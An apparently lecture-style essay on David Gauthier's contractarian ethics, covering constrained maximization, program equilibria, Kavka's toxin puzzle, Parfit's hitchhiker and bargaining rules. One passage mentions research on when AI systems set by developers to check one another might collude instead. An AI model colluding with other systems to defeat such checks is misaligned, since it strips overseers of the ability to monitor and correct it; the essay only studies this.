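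The lecture argues that egoism defeats itself, but first shows why the obvious argument for this fails. Suppose ten people can each buy one unit of something that benefits everybody, such as clean water. A unit costs its buyer $5 and is worth $1 to each of the ten. If they all buy, each comes out $5 ahead. But if *n* of the others buy, someone who also buys ends up with *n* − 4 dollars and someone who doesn't ends up with *n*. So nobody buys, and they all get nothing. An egoist can accept all this, because he did as well as he could given the others' choices, and it was those choices that hurt him.

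To convince the egoist, Gauthier therefore has to show that the egoist's own way of choosing makes him worse off. Gauthier argues that it does so by affecting the situations the egoist faces. If other people can see that the egoist will defect, those who would have cooperated with him will defect too. He makes the most of his opportunities, but they are worse than a cooperative person's.

### Two dispositions

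*Morals by Agreement* compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act that benefits him most, so he defects in a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with those she expects to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit her more, and she defects against everyone else. She also requires the terms of cooperation to be roughly fair, and Gauthier defines fairness with a theory of bargaining.

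Gauthier's constrained maximizer doesn't need to be certain that her partner will cooperate. She cooperates when she expects to get more by doing so than she would if everyone simply maximized. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *s*, cooperating gives her 3*s* on average, and universal defection would give her 1, so she cooperates when *s* is more than 1/3. Defecting would always give her more, but she still cooperates. Someone who cooperates only because it will benefit her later is not constrained in this sense, so Ann and Ben could both be straightforward maximizers and still cooperate in a repeated game.

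If everyone's disposition is completely visible and a share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers, a constrained maximizer gets 3 when she meets another and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2*r*. A straightforward maximizer always gets 1, because nobody cooperates with him. Gauthier points out that even if each person faced such a choice only once, a visibly cooperative person would do better with cooperative partners and no worse with the rest. Choosing to become such a person would be "the egoist's last act as an egoist."

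### How well people must read one another

Nobody's character is completely visible, but people often predict one another successfully. Gauthier assumes that they are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions imperfectly but better than chance. To test whether this is enough to make constrained maximization rational, he uses two probabilities. The first, *p*, is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate. The second, *q*, is the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator and is exploited. In all other cases both players defect.

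With another constrained maximizer, a constrained maximizer gets 3 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2*p* on average. With a straightforward maximizer she gets 0 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise, or 1 − *q*. Weighting these by how often she meets each kind of partner gives

*r*(1 + 2*p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximizer gets 5 from a constrained maximizer whom he fools and 1 from anyone else, for an average of 1 + 4*rq*. Constrained maximization pays better if

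2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 4*rq*.

Moving the terms with *q* to one side and dividing by 2*rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

A successful cheat gains 4 over mutual defection and a successful cooperator gains 2, and the 2 in the condition is the ratio of these gains. So even in a population made up almost entirely of constrained maximizers, they must be at least twice as likely to recognize one another as to be fooled. The fraction reflects the risk of meeting cheats, and it grows quickly when cooperators are rare.

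Restating this requirement in terms of accuracy makes it easier to see how demanding it is. Suppose a constrained maximizer judges any partner correctly with the same probability *a*, and two people judge each other independently. Then *p* is *a*², because both have to be right, and *q* is 1 − *a*.

| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must exceed | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 | 74% |
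| 50% | 2.5 | 77% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 88% |
| 1% | 51.5 | 98% |

Doing somewhat better than chance is not good enough, and the required accuracy rises with the gain from exploitation. If exploiting a cooperator yielded 21 instead of 5, the 2 in the formula would become 10, and constrained maximization would be advantageous only if cooperators were fooled less than a tenth of the time, even if they never failed to recognize one another. As with the Foole and his throne, the argument is weakest when the potential gain is largest.

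The formula leaves out the case where two constrained maximizers meet and only one trusts the other, so that she gets 0 and her partner gets 5. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) revises the model to allow for accidental exploitation. With the payoffs used here, counting these accidents helps Gauthier, because two people who get 5 and 0 do better on average than two who get 1 each. When half the population are constrained maximizers, the accuracy needed falls from 77% to 68%.

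Franssen's more serious objection is that the argument applies only to a single person entering a population of people who follow fixed rules instead of choosing rationally. Solving the inequality for *r* shows that constrained maximization is the better choice when *r* is more than *q*/(2*p* − 3*q*). If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, more than a fifth of the population must already practice it. If everyone does, each gets 2.6, and a lone straightforward maximizer would get 1.8. If nobody does, each gets 1, and a lone constrained maximizer would get 0.8. Both populations are therefore stable. A newcomer can take *r* as given, but when everyone chooses a disposition at once, their choices determine *r*. They are then in an assurance game like the one between retaliators and constant defectors. Gauthier gives people a good reason to be moral if enough others are, but he doesn't show that rational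 people who start as straightforward maximizers would become constrained ones.

### Why not just pretend?

The obvious objection is that a clever egoist would only pretend to be a constrained maximizer. Gauthier admits that pretending is sometimes the better policy, but says nobody can show that it always is. Other people may be too good at detecting pretense, or keeping it up may be too great a strain. In those cases, the best way to get the benefits of being cooperative is to be cooperative. Gyges' ring would not help the egoist much against people who can detect pretense, because they respond to his character and the ring hides only his actions. Glaucon seems to have anticipated this, because he also gave his unjust man a spotless reputation.

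The number *q* is the probability that pretense succeeds. The formula uses one value of *q* for everyone, but people differ in how well they lie and judge character. Suppose again that *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.2, and half the population are constrained maximizers. A constrained maximizer then gets 1.7 on average. A straightforward maximizer who fools constrained maximizers with probability *q*′ gets 1 + 2*q*′, so he does better than they do if he can fool them more than 35% of the time, which is far from perfect deception. The argument therefore works best for people who judge character well and lie badly, and a talented liar may have no reason to become a constrained maximizer.

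Gauthier expects cooperators to get better at identifying one another and at making their own dispositions known, because they have so much to gain. But cheats have just as much reason to get better at passing as cooperators, and Gauthier's model doesn't determine who will win. That is an empirical question, and Robert Frank later looked for an answer in the way people display emotions.

### A more selective cooperator

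Even if pretense fails, there may be better dispositions than the two that Gauthier compares. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson investigated this by writing dispositions as computer programs that could read and run one another. This approach changes the question from how to act in a Prisoner's Dilemma to what kind of player to build.

When two programs' moves depend on each other, they can fail to make a move at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a program that copies its opponent's move playing against one that does the opposite, so that no pair of moves satisfies both. Constrained maximizers also have a problem. When two players each cooperate only if the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit that rule. Danielson built an approximation of a constrained maximizer that cooperates with a copy of itself, though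 it cannot deal with every possible opponent.

He also built a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in return for cooperation and defect in return for defection. A constrained maximizer cooperates with someone who cooperates with everybody, but a reciprocal cooperator exploits that person. The table shows the payoff to the player on the left when all dispositions are visible.

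| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Constrained | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Constrained** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reciprocal** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximizer, and it does better against unconditional cooperators. This is a problem for Gauthier, who argues that one should become a constrained maximizer because it is in one's interest. By the same reasoning, one should become a reciprocal cooperator instead. But a reciprocal cooperator cheats exactly those people who would never cheat anyone, and few people would call such a disposition moral.

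Gauthier could reply that unconditional cooperators are rare, but in a population of constrained maximizers they get 3 like everyone else, so nothing stops them from becoming common, and then they attract exploiters. A better reply might be that constrained maximizers could learn to shun anyone who exploits the innocent. A reciprocal cooperator would then get 1 from them instead of 3. Whether shunning benefited those who practiced it would depend on how many people did so and how many innocents there were to exploit. With more than two dispositions to choose from, it is difficult to say which is best without knowing which dispositions other people have, so Gauthier's argument supports conditional cooperation much more strongly than it supports the particular conditions he favors.

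### Programs that read one another

Computer scientists and game theorists have studied the same idea without Gauthier's interest in morality. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses a move. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program through four works, from R. Preston McAfee in 1984 to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither can gain by changing programs. The pair of programs is therefore an equilibrium even though the dilemma is played only once.

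Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium and proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each gets at least 1. Reading each other's code therefore solves the problem of trust but still allows one-sided bargains like Ann's with Ben.

Tennenholtz's equilibrium is also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if someone from another community writes a slightly different version of the program, the two versions will defect against each other, even though both were written to cooperate. People who required such an exact match could cooperate with almost nobody.

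One remedy is to have the programs prove things about each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without having the same code and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When it plays a copy of itself, each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's choice. This seems circular, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves the problem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate". If S were provable, both programs would find the proof, given enough time to search, and both would cooperate, so S would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem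 it can prove S. The programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

That gives a precise answer to the worry that two constrained maximizers might wait for each other forever, but it requires programs simple enough to reason about. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers another remedy that only requires running the opponent. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the move it sees. When two such programs meet, each simulation may contain another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The program simulating it copies that move, as does each program before it, so both players cooperate. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating.

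With three players, the simulations may never stop, because each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having the programs share a source of random numbers, so that they agree on how deep the simulations go. These programs can sustain nearly all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's can. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, no simulation-based method can sustain all of these outcomes.

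All these programs can read each other's complete code, whereas Gauthier's people are only translucent. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give each program only a probabilistic belief about which opponent it faces. They took eight programs, including one that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and varied their transparency and caution. Transparency is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, and caution is the probability a program must assign to suitable opponents before it cooperates. They then looked for equilibria and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread.

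Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required a probability of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, while at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. When they required 50%, the threshold was only 0.14 or 0.07, depending on whether the signal came from the programs' behavior or from their code. When they required certainty, only complete transparency was enough. The sharpness of the threshold depends partly on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs, but cooperation emerges at high transparency whatever the answer. These results are good support for Gauthier's claim that imperfect reading can be enough, at least among agents that cannot depart from their programs.

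Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result about pretense. Suppose that for every program a player might submit, there is another that looks the same to the opponent and makes whatever move the player likes. Then the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. So the signal can support cooperation only if it reveals how someone would act in the dilemma itself, whatever else it reveals. If people observe a man only when he has little to gain by cheating, he can be honest every time and still cheat when he has more to gain.

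Cooperation is not always welcome in this research. Duclaux and colleagues ask when AI systems that developers have set to check one another might collude instead. Gauthier made the same point about his two prisoners, saying that the rest of us may be thankful if there is no honor among thieves. Constrained maximizers keep their agreements with their partners, but this gives them no reason to consider people outside the arrangement.

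The larger difference between programs and people is that a program does what its code says, while a person who has won her partner's trust can still change her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why either player should expect the other to carry out a visible intention if the other would do better by ignoring it. Danielson can avoid the question because he is designing agents, but Gauthier is advising them, so he has to show that it is rational to act on the disposition as well as to have it.

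Gauthier later changed his account of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2013 he no longer described the parties to a moral agreement as maximizers of any kind, but as rational cooperators, who seek an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. They are still self-interested, but they do not want to leave the benefits of cooperation unclaimed. This makes it much easier to explain why they cooperate. But the attraction of Gauthier's original argument was that it started from the egoist's own view that being rational means maximizing, and an egoist who holds that view will want to know why he should accept the new account.

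## The toxin puzzle: rational dispositions and rational acts

A constrained maximizer who has won her partner's trust could still gain by defecting. Gauthier says she should cooperate, because her disposition requires it and the disposition benefits her. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) devised a case that tests this reasoning without involving a partner.

An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight you intend to drink it the following afternoon, he will pay you a million dollars in the morning. A brain scanner that you trust completely will show him whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the afternoon, and you are free to change your mind.

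Intending to drink is harder than it sounds, because you don't intend to drink if you plan to change your mind tomorrow. The billionaire's terms forbid giving yourself a reason to drink, such as by hiring someone to kill you if you don't or signing a contract that would hand all your money to the political party you like least. They also forbid hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

Kavka thinks intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, not commands people give themselves. If they were commands, you could give one at midnight and collect the money. But the money is a reason only to intend to drink the toxin, and by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink it. People cannot intend whatever it would benefit them to intend, any more than they can believe whatever it would benefit them to believe.

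Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire a cooperative disposition, and infers that it is rational to act on it. The inference is easy to accept when breaking an agreement lets down a partner, but nobody suffers if you pour the toxin away. If the inference is sound, you should drink the toxin, and because you know this tonight, you can form the intention and win the million. If it is unsound, Gauthier has shown that people benefit from being disposed to keep agreements, but not that they have reason to keep them.

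### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that the inference is unsound. In one of his cases, now known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a man's car breaks down in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he can pay her. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he wouldn't pay. The stranger can tell, and she leaves him there. He can't solve the problem by deciding to keep his promise, because he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do.

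Suppose the lift is worth $1,000 to him and the reward is $100. A trustworthy man would get home and end up $900 better off than this one. Parfit therefore agrees that it would be rational for the man to become trustworthy if he could, but denies that this would make it rational to pay, because once he is home he would be giving up $100 for nothing he doesn't already have. Parfit calls such cases "rational irrationality".

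One of his examples adapts an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family whether or not he gets the gold, since they could identify the robber's car. So the man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, and tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants them killed. Threats don't work on someone in this state, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, and reversing its effects while the robber was there would have been irrational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

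The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a milder example. Eccentric Ed offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You press it, go home with the money, and hear your roommate shout the word. Carlsmith leans toward thinking that tearing out your hair would not be rational, though pressing the button was.

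These examples count heavily against a general rule that it is rational to act on any disposition it was rational to acquire. They count less against Gauthier's own use of the inference, because Ed pays you for pressing the button, whatever you do afterward, while the stranger gives the man a lift only if she expects him to pay. Carlsmith thinks this difference affects his intuition about the case.

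### Acts that express a good disposition

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier held that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that benefits the person who has it. On this view the man in the desert should pay, and you should drink the toxin. Gauthier also used this view to reply to Hume's sensible knave. He wrote that someone with the right disposition isn't able to take advantage of the exceptions the knave looks for, and rightly thinks doing so would be irrational.

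Parfit tested this view with a story about two men on a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, which lets him keep the other as a slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats and letting his master see the change. Then the master forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the other man gives him a coconut. The former slave knows that the master will do it. Gauthier wrote that he was "unmoved" and accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die, because the man had good reason to become someone who ignores threats.

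Gauthier also denied that the drugged man's behavior was irrational, because it convinced the robber to give up. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied with a case in which the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so the man's behavior has no good effects. If the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, Gauthier has to call this rational, since it results from a state that benefits the man. This is very hard to believe, and it seems enough to defeat the 1986 view.

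Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, emphasizes Gauthier's claim that a fully rational person can reflect on her own standard of deliberation and change it. Gauthier argues that someone who starts by judging each act by its benefits will see that she would do better to judge dispositions that way instead, so it is rational for her to switch.

Parfit answers with an objection he credits to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If her original standard is correct, the new one is false, because the two conflict. If the original standard is incorrect, what it recommends doesn't matter. A belief about rationality isn't true just because it would benefit her. Gauthier conceded something close to this when he imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. He said it would be rational to hold those beliefs, but he still called them false.

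### Better off than with no commitment

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) proposed a more careful account, using a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later, and both would gain by harvesting together. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbor has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping in return. The neighbor will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will return the help, and the farmer can't sincerely do this if he thinks he will have sufficient reason to break his word. Gauthier concludes that to get the benefits of being trusted, the farmer must regard keeping his word as the rational thing to do.

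On the new account, an earlier act restricts people now only if they could not have performed it while intending to do what they are now considering. The farmer could not have given a sincere assurance while intending to break it, so the assurance restricts him. Even then, he should keep it only if he expects to end up better off than if he had made no commitment. Someone who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 should still pay, provided that the object is worth $100 to them. But someone who promises to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting an important interview, should break the promise if the meeting matters little.

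The man in the desert passes this test, since paying leaves him $900 better off than if he had promised nothing. So does the toxin drinker, who ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness instead of neither. Gauthier thinks it would be mad not to be the sort of person who would drink. You would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, he says, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin, if that would convince the billionaire. He argues that it is better to make up your mind to drink and save yourself the night's misery. But someone who has only made up her mind still has to choose to drink in the morning, when someone on the couch would have no choice left to make. The comparison shows that it would be worth being bound, which Kavka never denied.

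The 1994 account does handle Parfit's and Carlsmith's examples better. You can press Ed's button while intending to keep your hair, and a man can take the drug while intending to leave his manuscripts alone, so neither act restricts what it is rational to do later. The former slave should hand over the coconut, because being blown up is worse than the life he would have had if he had never become a threat-ignorer. Gauthier also withdrew his earlier defense of nuclear deterrence. People who carry out a failed threat normally end up worse off than if they had never made it, so he concluded that carrying one out is normally irrational. He made an exception for a policy of making threats if its overall benefits outweigh the harm of carrying out the threats that fail, but no policy could justify a threat to bring about one's own ruin.

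Parfit's coconut example can be changed to count against this rule too, using an objection he made to a closely related version. Suppose that ignoring threats once saved the former slave's life. He has then gained from his disposition even if it kills him now, so under Gauthier's rule he should refuse to hand over the coconut and die, even though a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier could avoid this by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it still benefits the person. But then the man in the desert shouldn't pay once he gets home, because being trustworthy has already done all it can for him, and a driver who could predict this would leave him stranded.

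Gauthier himself raised the problem of bad luck. Suppose that the farmer gets 5 by harvesting alone, while exchanging help gives him 8 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. Assuring his neighbor of help whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him on average, more than harvesting alone. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him worse off than if he had never given it, so it is not rational to keep it, and he can sincerely offer to help only if he is lucky. The neighbor gets 9 by working alone, 10 if the farmer returns his help, and 0 if the farmer doesn't. The conditional offer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbor, so he turns it down.

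Gauthier again considers policies. A person who gives many such assurances may do better overall by keeping all of them, including the unlucky ones. But he admitted that no account of reasons can guarantee that people who act on their reasons do as well as possible from every point in time. This weakens his complaint that on Kavka's view a rational person has to outwit her own rationality, because on Gauthier's view, too, a person's rationality sometimes prevents her from forming intentions she would benefit from having.

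### Cooperators instead of maximizers

Gauthier set out his later view, in which rational cooperators replace maximizers, in two papers published in 2013. *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (Gauthier 2013) argues that rational people carry out an agreed outcome instead of looking for their best reply to one another. "Twenty-Five On" revisits *Morals by Agreement*. In a review of Gauthier's essay collection *Rational Deliberation*, the philosopher Paul Hurley writes that Gauthier now dismissed as a "dogma" the idea that individual actions are rational only if they maximize. Gauthier found it implausible that people could interact with complete rationality and still leave unclaimed benefits that some of them could have had without making the others worse off. An outcome that leaves no such benefits unclaimed is called Pareto-optimal.

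This gives the man in the desert a straightforward reason to pay. He and the stranger both do better if she drives him home for $100 than if she leaves him there. Pareto-optimality is not quite enough to show this, because a free lift is also Pareto-optimal. She could get her $100 only at his expense. Gauthier therefore also needs to require that both gain, and he needs a principle for dividing the gains, which belongs to his theory of bargaining.

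In the toxin puzzle, by contrast, drinking once the money is in your account would make you ill and benefit nobody, so not drinking wastes no opportunity for mutual gain. The 2013 view therefore seems to support paying the stranger without giving you any reason to drink the toxin, which is probably what most people would say about the two cases. If it gives you no reason to drink, it also implies that a rational person can't get the million dollars, as Kavka thought.

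A maximizer can reply that two people can each choose rationally and still get a poor result together, because neither of them chooses the result. The man on his doorstep wants to know why he should pay for the benefits of cooperation he has already received. Gauthier's best answer may be the comparison with friendship that Hurley describes. Only people who treat a friend's needs as reasons in themselves can have the benefits of friendship, and Gauthier thinks the same is true of morality. This fits the experience of people who keep promises, who rarely recalculate the benefits when the time comes to keep them. But this answer relies on reasons other than benefit, so it cannot persuade someone who recognizes only benefit as a reason.

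### Choosing a policy

Some decision theorists evaluate policies instead of acts. In updateless and functional decision theory, roughly, an agent acts on the policy or way of deciding that does best overall, given that other people may predict it. Suppose that the stranger in the desert judges correctly with probability *a* whether a man will pay, and gives a lift to anyone she thinks will. A man who pays averages 900*a* dollars and a man who doesn't averages 1,000(1 − *a*), so paying is the better policy if *a* is more than about 53%. Drinking the toxin is also the better policy if the scanner can tell who would really drink. If it detects only a sincere intention, someone who forms that intention and then changes their mind does best, but nobody can plan to do this. Ed pays people for pressing a button and doesn't predict what they will do, so the best policy is to press it and resist the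 urge if you can.

These theories explain the difference between the cases better than Gauthier's 1986 view does, but they don't answer Parfit. He can say that the man at his door is no longer uncertain about anything, and that the theories only recommend the policy that would have been profitable to adopt. People who follow them end up richer, but that doesn't settle the matter, because Parfit already accepts that irrationality sometimes brings rewards.

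The idea of evaluating policies also doesn't determine when a person should choose the policy, or imagine choosing it. Textbook cases specify a starting point and a set of probabilities, but real people begin to reflect when they already know a great deal about themselves. A rich man may see no benefit in a policy of helping the poor if he chooses in light of what he knows today, but he may see a great deal of benefit if he imagines choosing before he knew whether he would be rich or poor.

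### Agreements nobody made

Gauthier faces a harder version of this problem because his moral rules are the terms people would have accepted in a bargain that never took place. Carlsmith varies his example to show the difficulty. Suppose you foolishly turned Ed down, and you are at home without the money when your roommate shouts "Eureka!" It would have been rational to acquire the disposition to tear out your hair, but that is plainly no reason to tear it out now. It is even less of a reason if you have never met Ed, though some imaginary offer would always have made the disposition worth having. If a rational commitment binds at all, it seems to bind only someone who actually made it.

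A constrained maximizer can reply that she really has her disposition, and that the imaginary bargain only determines what it requires. But her reason for having it was that other people would otherwise refuse to deal with her. Depending on what they are like, they might still deal with someone who held out for somewhat better terms than the ideal bargain allows. If they would, her own interest gives her no reason to observe the ideal terms.

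Gauthier replied in 2013 that following the terms people would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to being a voluntary association. That is an attractive ideal, and it gives people who share it a reason to follow the terms. But Gauthier originally set out to convince someone who cared only about his own advantage, and that person may not care whether society resembles a voluntary association.

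## Gauthier's bargain and the people it leaves out

Gauthier's constrained maximizers insist on roughly fair terms, which he defines as the terms that rational, self-interested people would reach in an ideal bargain. Rawls also asks what people would agree to, but he imagines them behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their talents, wealth and social position, so nobody can hold out for rules that favor people like herself. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are. In his Stanford lecture, Gauthier says that Rawls uses rational choice as a tool for building a theory of justice, while he himself develops morality as part of the theory of rational choice. Gauthier therefore can't start by assuming that everyone counts equally.

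### Minimax relative concession

Each bargainer begins with a fallback, which is what she would have without an agreement. She then makes a maximum claim, the most she could get while leaving everyone else no worse off than their own fallbacks. If there is anything to gain by cooperating, the claims add up to more than there is to share, so people have to concede. Gauthier measures each concession as a fraction of what the person could have gained:

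relative concession = (maximum claim − actual share) / (maximum claim − fallback).

Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, selects the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. A person's relative concession is 0 if she gets her full claim and 1 if she gains nothing.

Suppose that Ann and Ben can produce 120 together, while Ann would have 20 alone and Ben 40. Ann can claim at most 80, because Ben won't accept less than 40, and Ben can claim at most 100. If they split the 120 equally, Ann concedes 20 of the 60 she could have gained, or a third, and Ben concedes 40 of his 60, or two thirds. Moving money from Ann to Ben evens out their concessions until each is one half, when Ann gets 50 and Ben gets 70. Gauthier's rule picks this division because any other would make one of them concede more than half. In simple cases like this, the rule gives each person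 their fallback plus an equal share of what cooperation adds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea is that a bargainer who wants as much as she can get will still agree if her concession seems reasonable next to other people's.

### Threats and the Lockean proviso

Now suppose that before they bargain, Ann uses force to cut what Ben would have alone from 40 to 10. Cooperation now adds 90 instead of 60, so the rule gives Ann 20 + 45 = 65 and Ben 10 + 45 = 55. Ann has gained 15 at Ben's expense without producing anything more. She would still gain even if using force left her unable to produce anything alone. Her fallback would then be 0, cooperation would add 110, and she would get 55, which is more than the 50 she would have had without force.

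Lehning points out in *Right Constraints* that any unfairness in the starting position carries over into the outcome of the bargain. Gauthier knew this and restricted the starting position with what he called the Lockean proviso, after a condition Locke placed on acquiring property. The proviso forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's, except where this is necessary to avoid worsening their own. Gauthier judges whether Ann has worsened Ben's position by comparing it with what Ben would have had in her absence, which is 40. The proviso therefore resets Ben's fallback to 40, and the bargain again gives him 70.

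The proviso does not require Ann to help Ben. If an illness had reduced his fallback to 10, she would not have worsened his position, and the fair terms would be 65 and 55.

The details of the proviso can also produce strange results. Carlsmith imagines two men, Big and Little, stranded on an island that grows enough fruit for one. The proviso seems to let Big take all the fruit, because he would have had it all if Little weren't there. It does not let him beat Little into growing him a garden as well. But if the island would have grown twice as much fruit with only one person on it, Little's presence has made Big worse off, and it begins to seem permissible for Big to make up his loss by beating Little into gardening.

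Gauthier defends the proviso with a parable. The masters in a slave society spend a great deal on coercion, and the slaves suffer from it. Someone suggests that both sides would gain if the masters freed the slaves and the slaves went on serving them willingly. The masters free the slaves and expect them to keep serving, but the former slaves see no reason to.

The same thing can happen to Ann and Ben. Suppose Ann's violence makes Ben's life without an agreement worth −30, while her own fallback is still 20. Cooperation would add 130, so the rule gives Ann 85 and Ben 35. Ben gladly accepts, because 35 is far better than −30. But Ann's violence was his only reason to accept these terms. Once she gives it up, he can get 40 by working alone, so he leaves.

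This is a good argument against expecting people to honor a coerced bargain once the coercion stops. It does not show that the masters had reason to free the slaves, and it doesn't apply to masters who can still use force. The argument is also weaker when the threat is milder. When Ann cuts Ben's fallback to 10, the bargain gives him 55, so he gains by keeping it even after she stops threatening him. He would refuse only if he were disposed to hold out for the 70 that the proviso entitles him to.

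### Can self-interest justify the terms?

Ben does have some reason to acquire that disposition. If Ann knows that he will reject anything less than 70, she gains nothing by threatening him. But Carlsmith points out that both sides can use this tactic. If Ann becomes someone who rejects anything less than 65, Ben has to give way or lose the partnership. Commitment helps whoever commits first, whether or not their terms are fair.

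Gauthier gives two reasons for excluding threats. First, he argues that if the talks failed, Ann wouldn't carry out a threat that would also hurt her, because she would gain nothing by it. Carlsmith finds this strange, since Gauthier thinks people can make themselves into agents who keep promises even at a loss to themselves. Second, Gauthier argues that carrying out threats is bad for both sides, so rational people would agree in advance not to make them. Carlsmith finds this more persuasive, but the argument depends on when they agree. Ann and Ben might both give up threats if they didn't know who would be stronger, but if Ann knew she was stronger, she would lose by giving them up.

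Lehning makes a related point. In Gauthier's theory, the agreement rests on the rights that the proviso protects, so Gauthier can't justify those rights by saying that people would agree to them. He needs some other argument that would convince a self-interested person, and the parable doesn't quite provide one.

The bargaining rule has a similar problem. Suppose that Ann and Ben each write down a demand, and that they get what they ask for if the demands add up to no more than 120, and their fallbacks otherwise. If Ben expects Ann to demand 75, his best reply is to demand 45, because that is more than 40. If Ann expects Ben to demand 45, her best reply is 75. So 75 and 45 is an equilibrium, and so is every other division of the 120 that gives Ann more than 20 and Ben more than 40. Instrumental rationality rules out wasting the gains, but it doesn't tell Ann and Ben how to share them. (How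 fair shares might evolve is a different question.)

Theorists narrow the possibilities with further assumptions. An important one is symmetry, the requirement that bargainers in identical positions get identical shares. The philosopher John Thrasher argued that contractarians aren't entitled to this assumption, because rationality doesn't imply it. Johanna Thoma replied that they can derive symmetry without moral assumptions. Even if Thoma is right about ideal bargainers, a stubborn person who could get 75 may ask why they should settle for what an ideal bargainer would get.

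There are also several symmetrical rules. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of the two people's gains. In the first example, this also gives 50 and 70, since 30 × 30 is the largest product of two gains that total 60. But suppose that Ann and Ben have to divide 100, that neither has a fallback, and that Ben has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 each. Gauthier's rule gives Ann about 67 and Ben about 33, so that each concedes a third of their maximum claim. Both rules are reasonable, and it is difficult to see how self-interest could decide between them.

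Real people also disagree about what matters, which makes a single contract hard to reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996) describes Gerald Gaus's argument that if the parties resemble real people, they may all prefer any of several contracts to none but rank those contracts differently. Theorists can get a single answer by making the parties more alike, but this leaves out the disagreement that made a contract necessary.

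By 2013 Gauthier had stopped treating the problem as a bargain between maximizers. His replacement rule, maximin proportionate gain, uses each person's cooperative minimum (what they get with none of the benefits of cooperation) and cooperative maximum (what they get with all of them). A person's proportionate gain is their actual gain divided by the difference between the two. The rule selects the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible.

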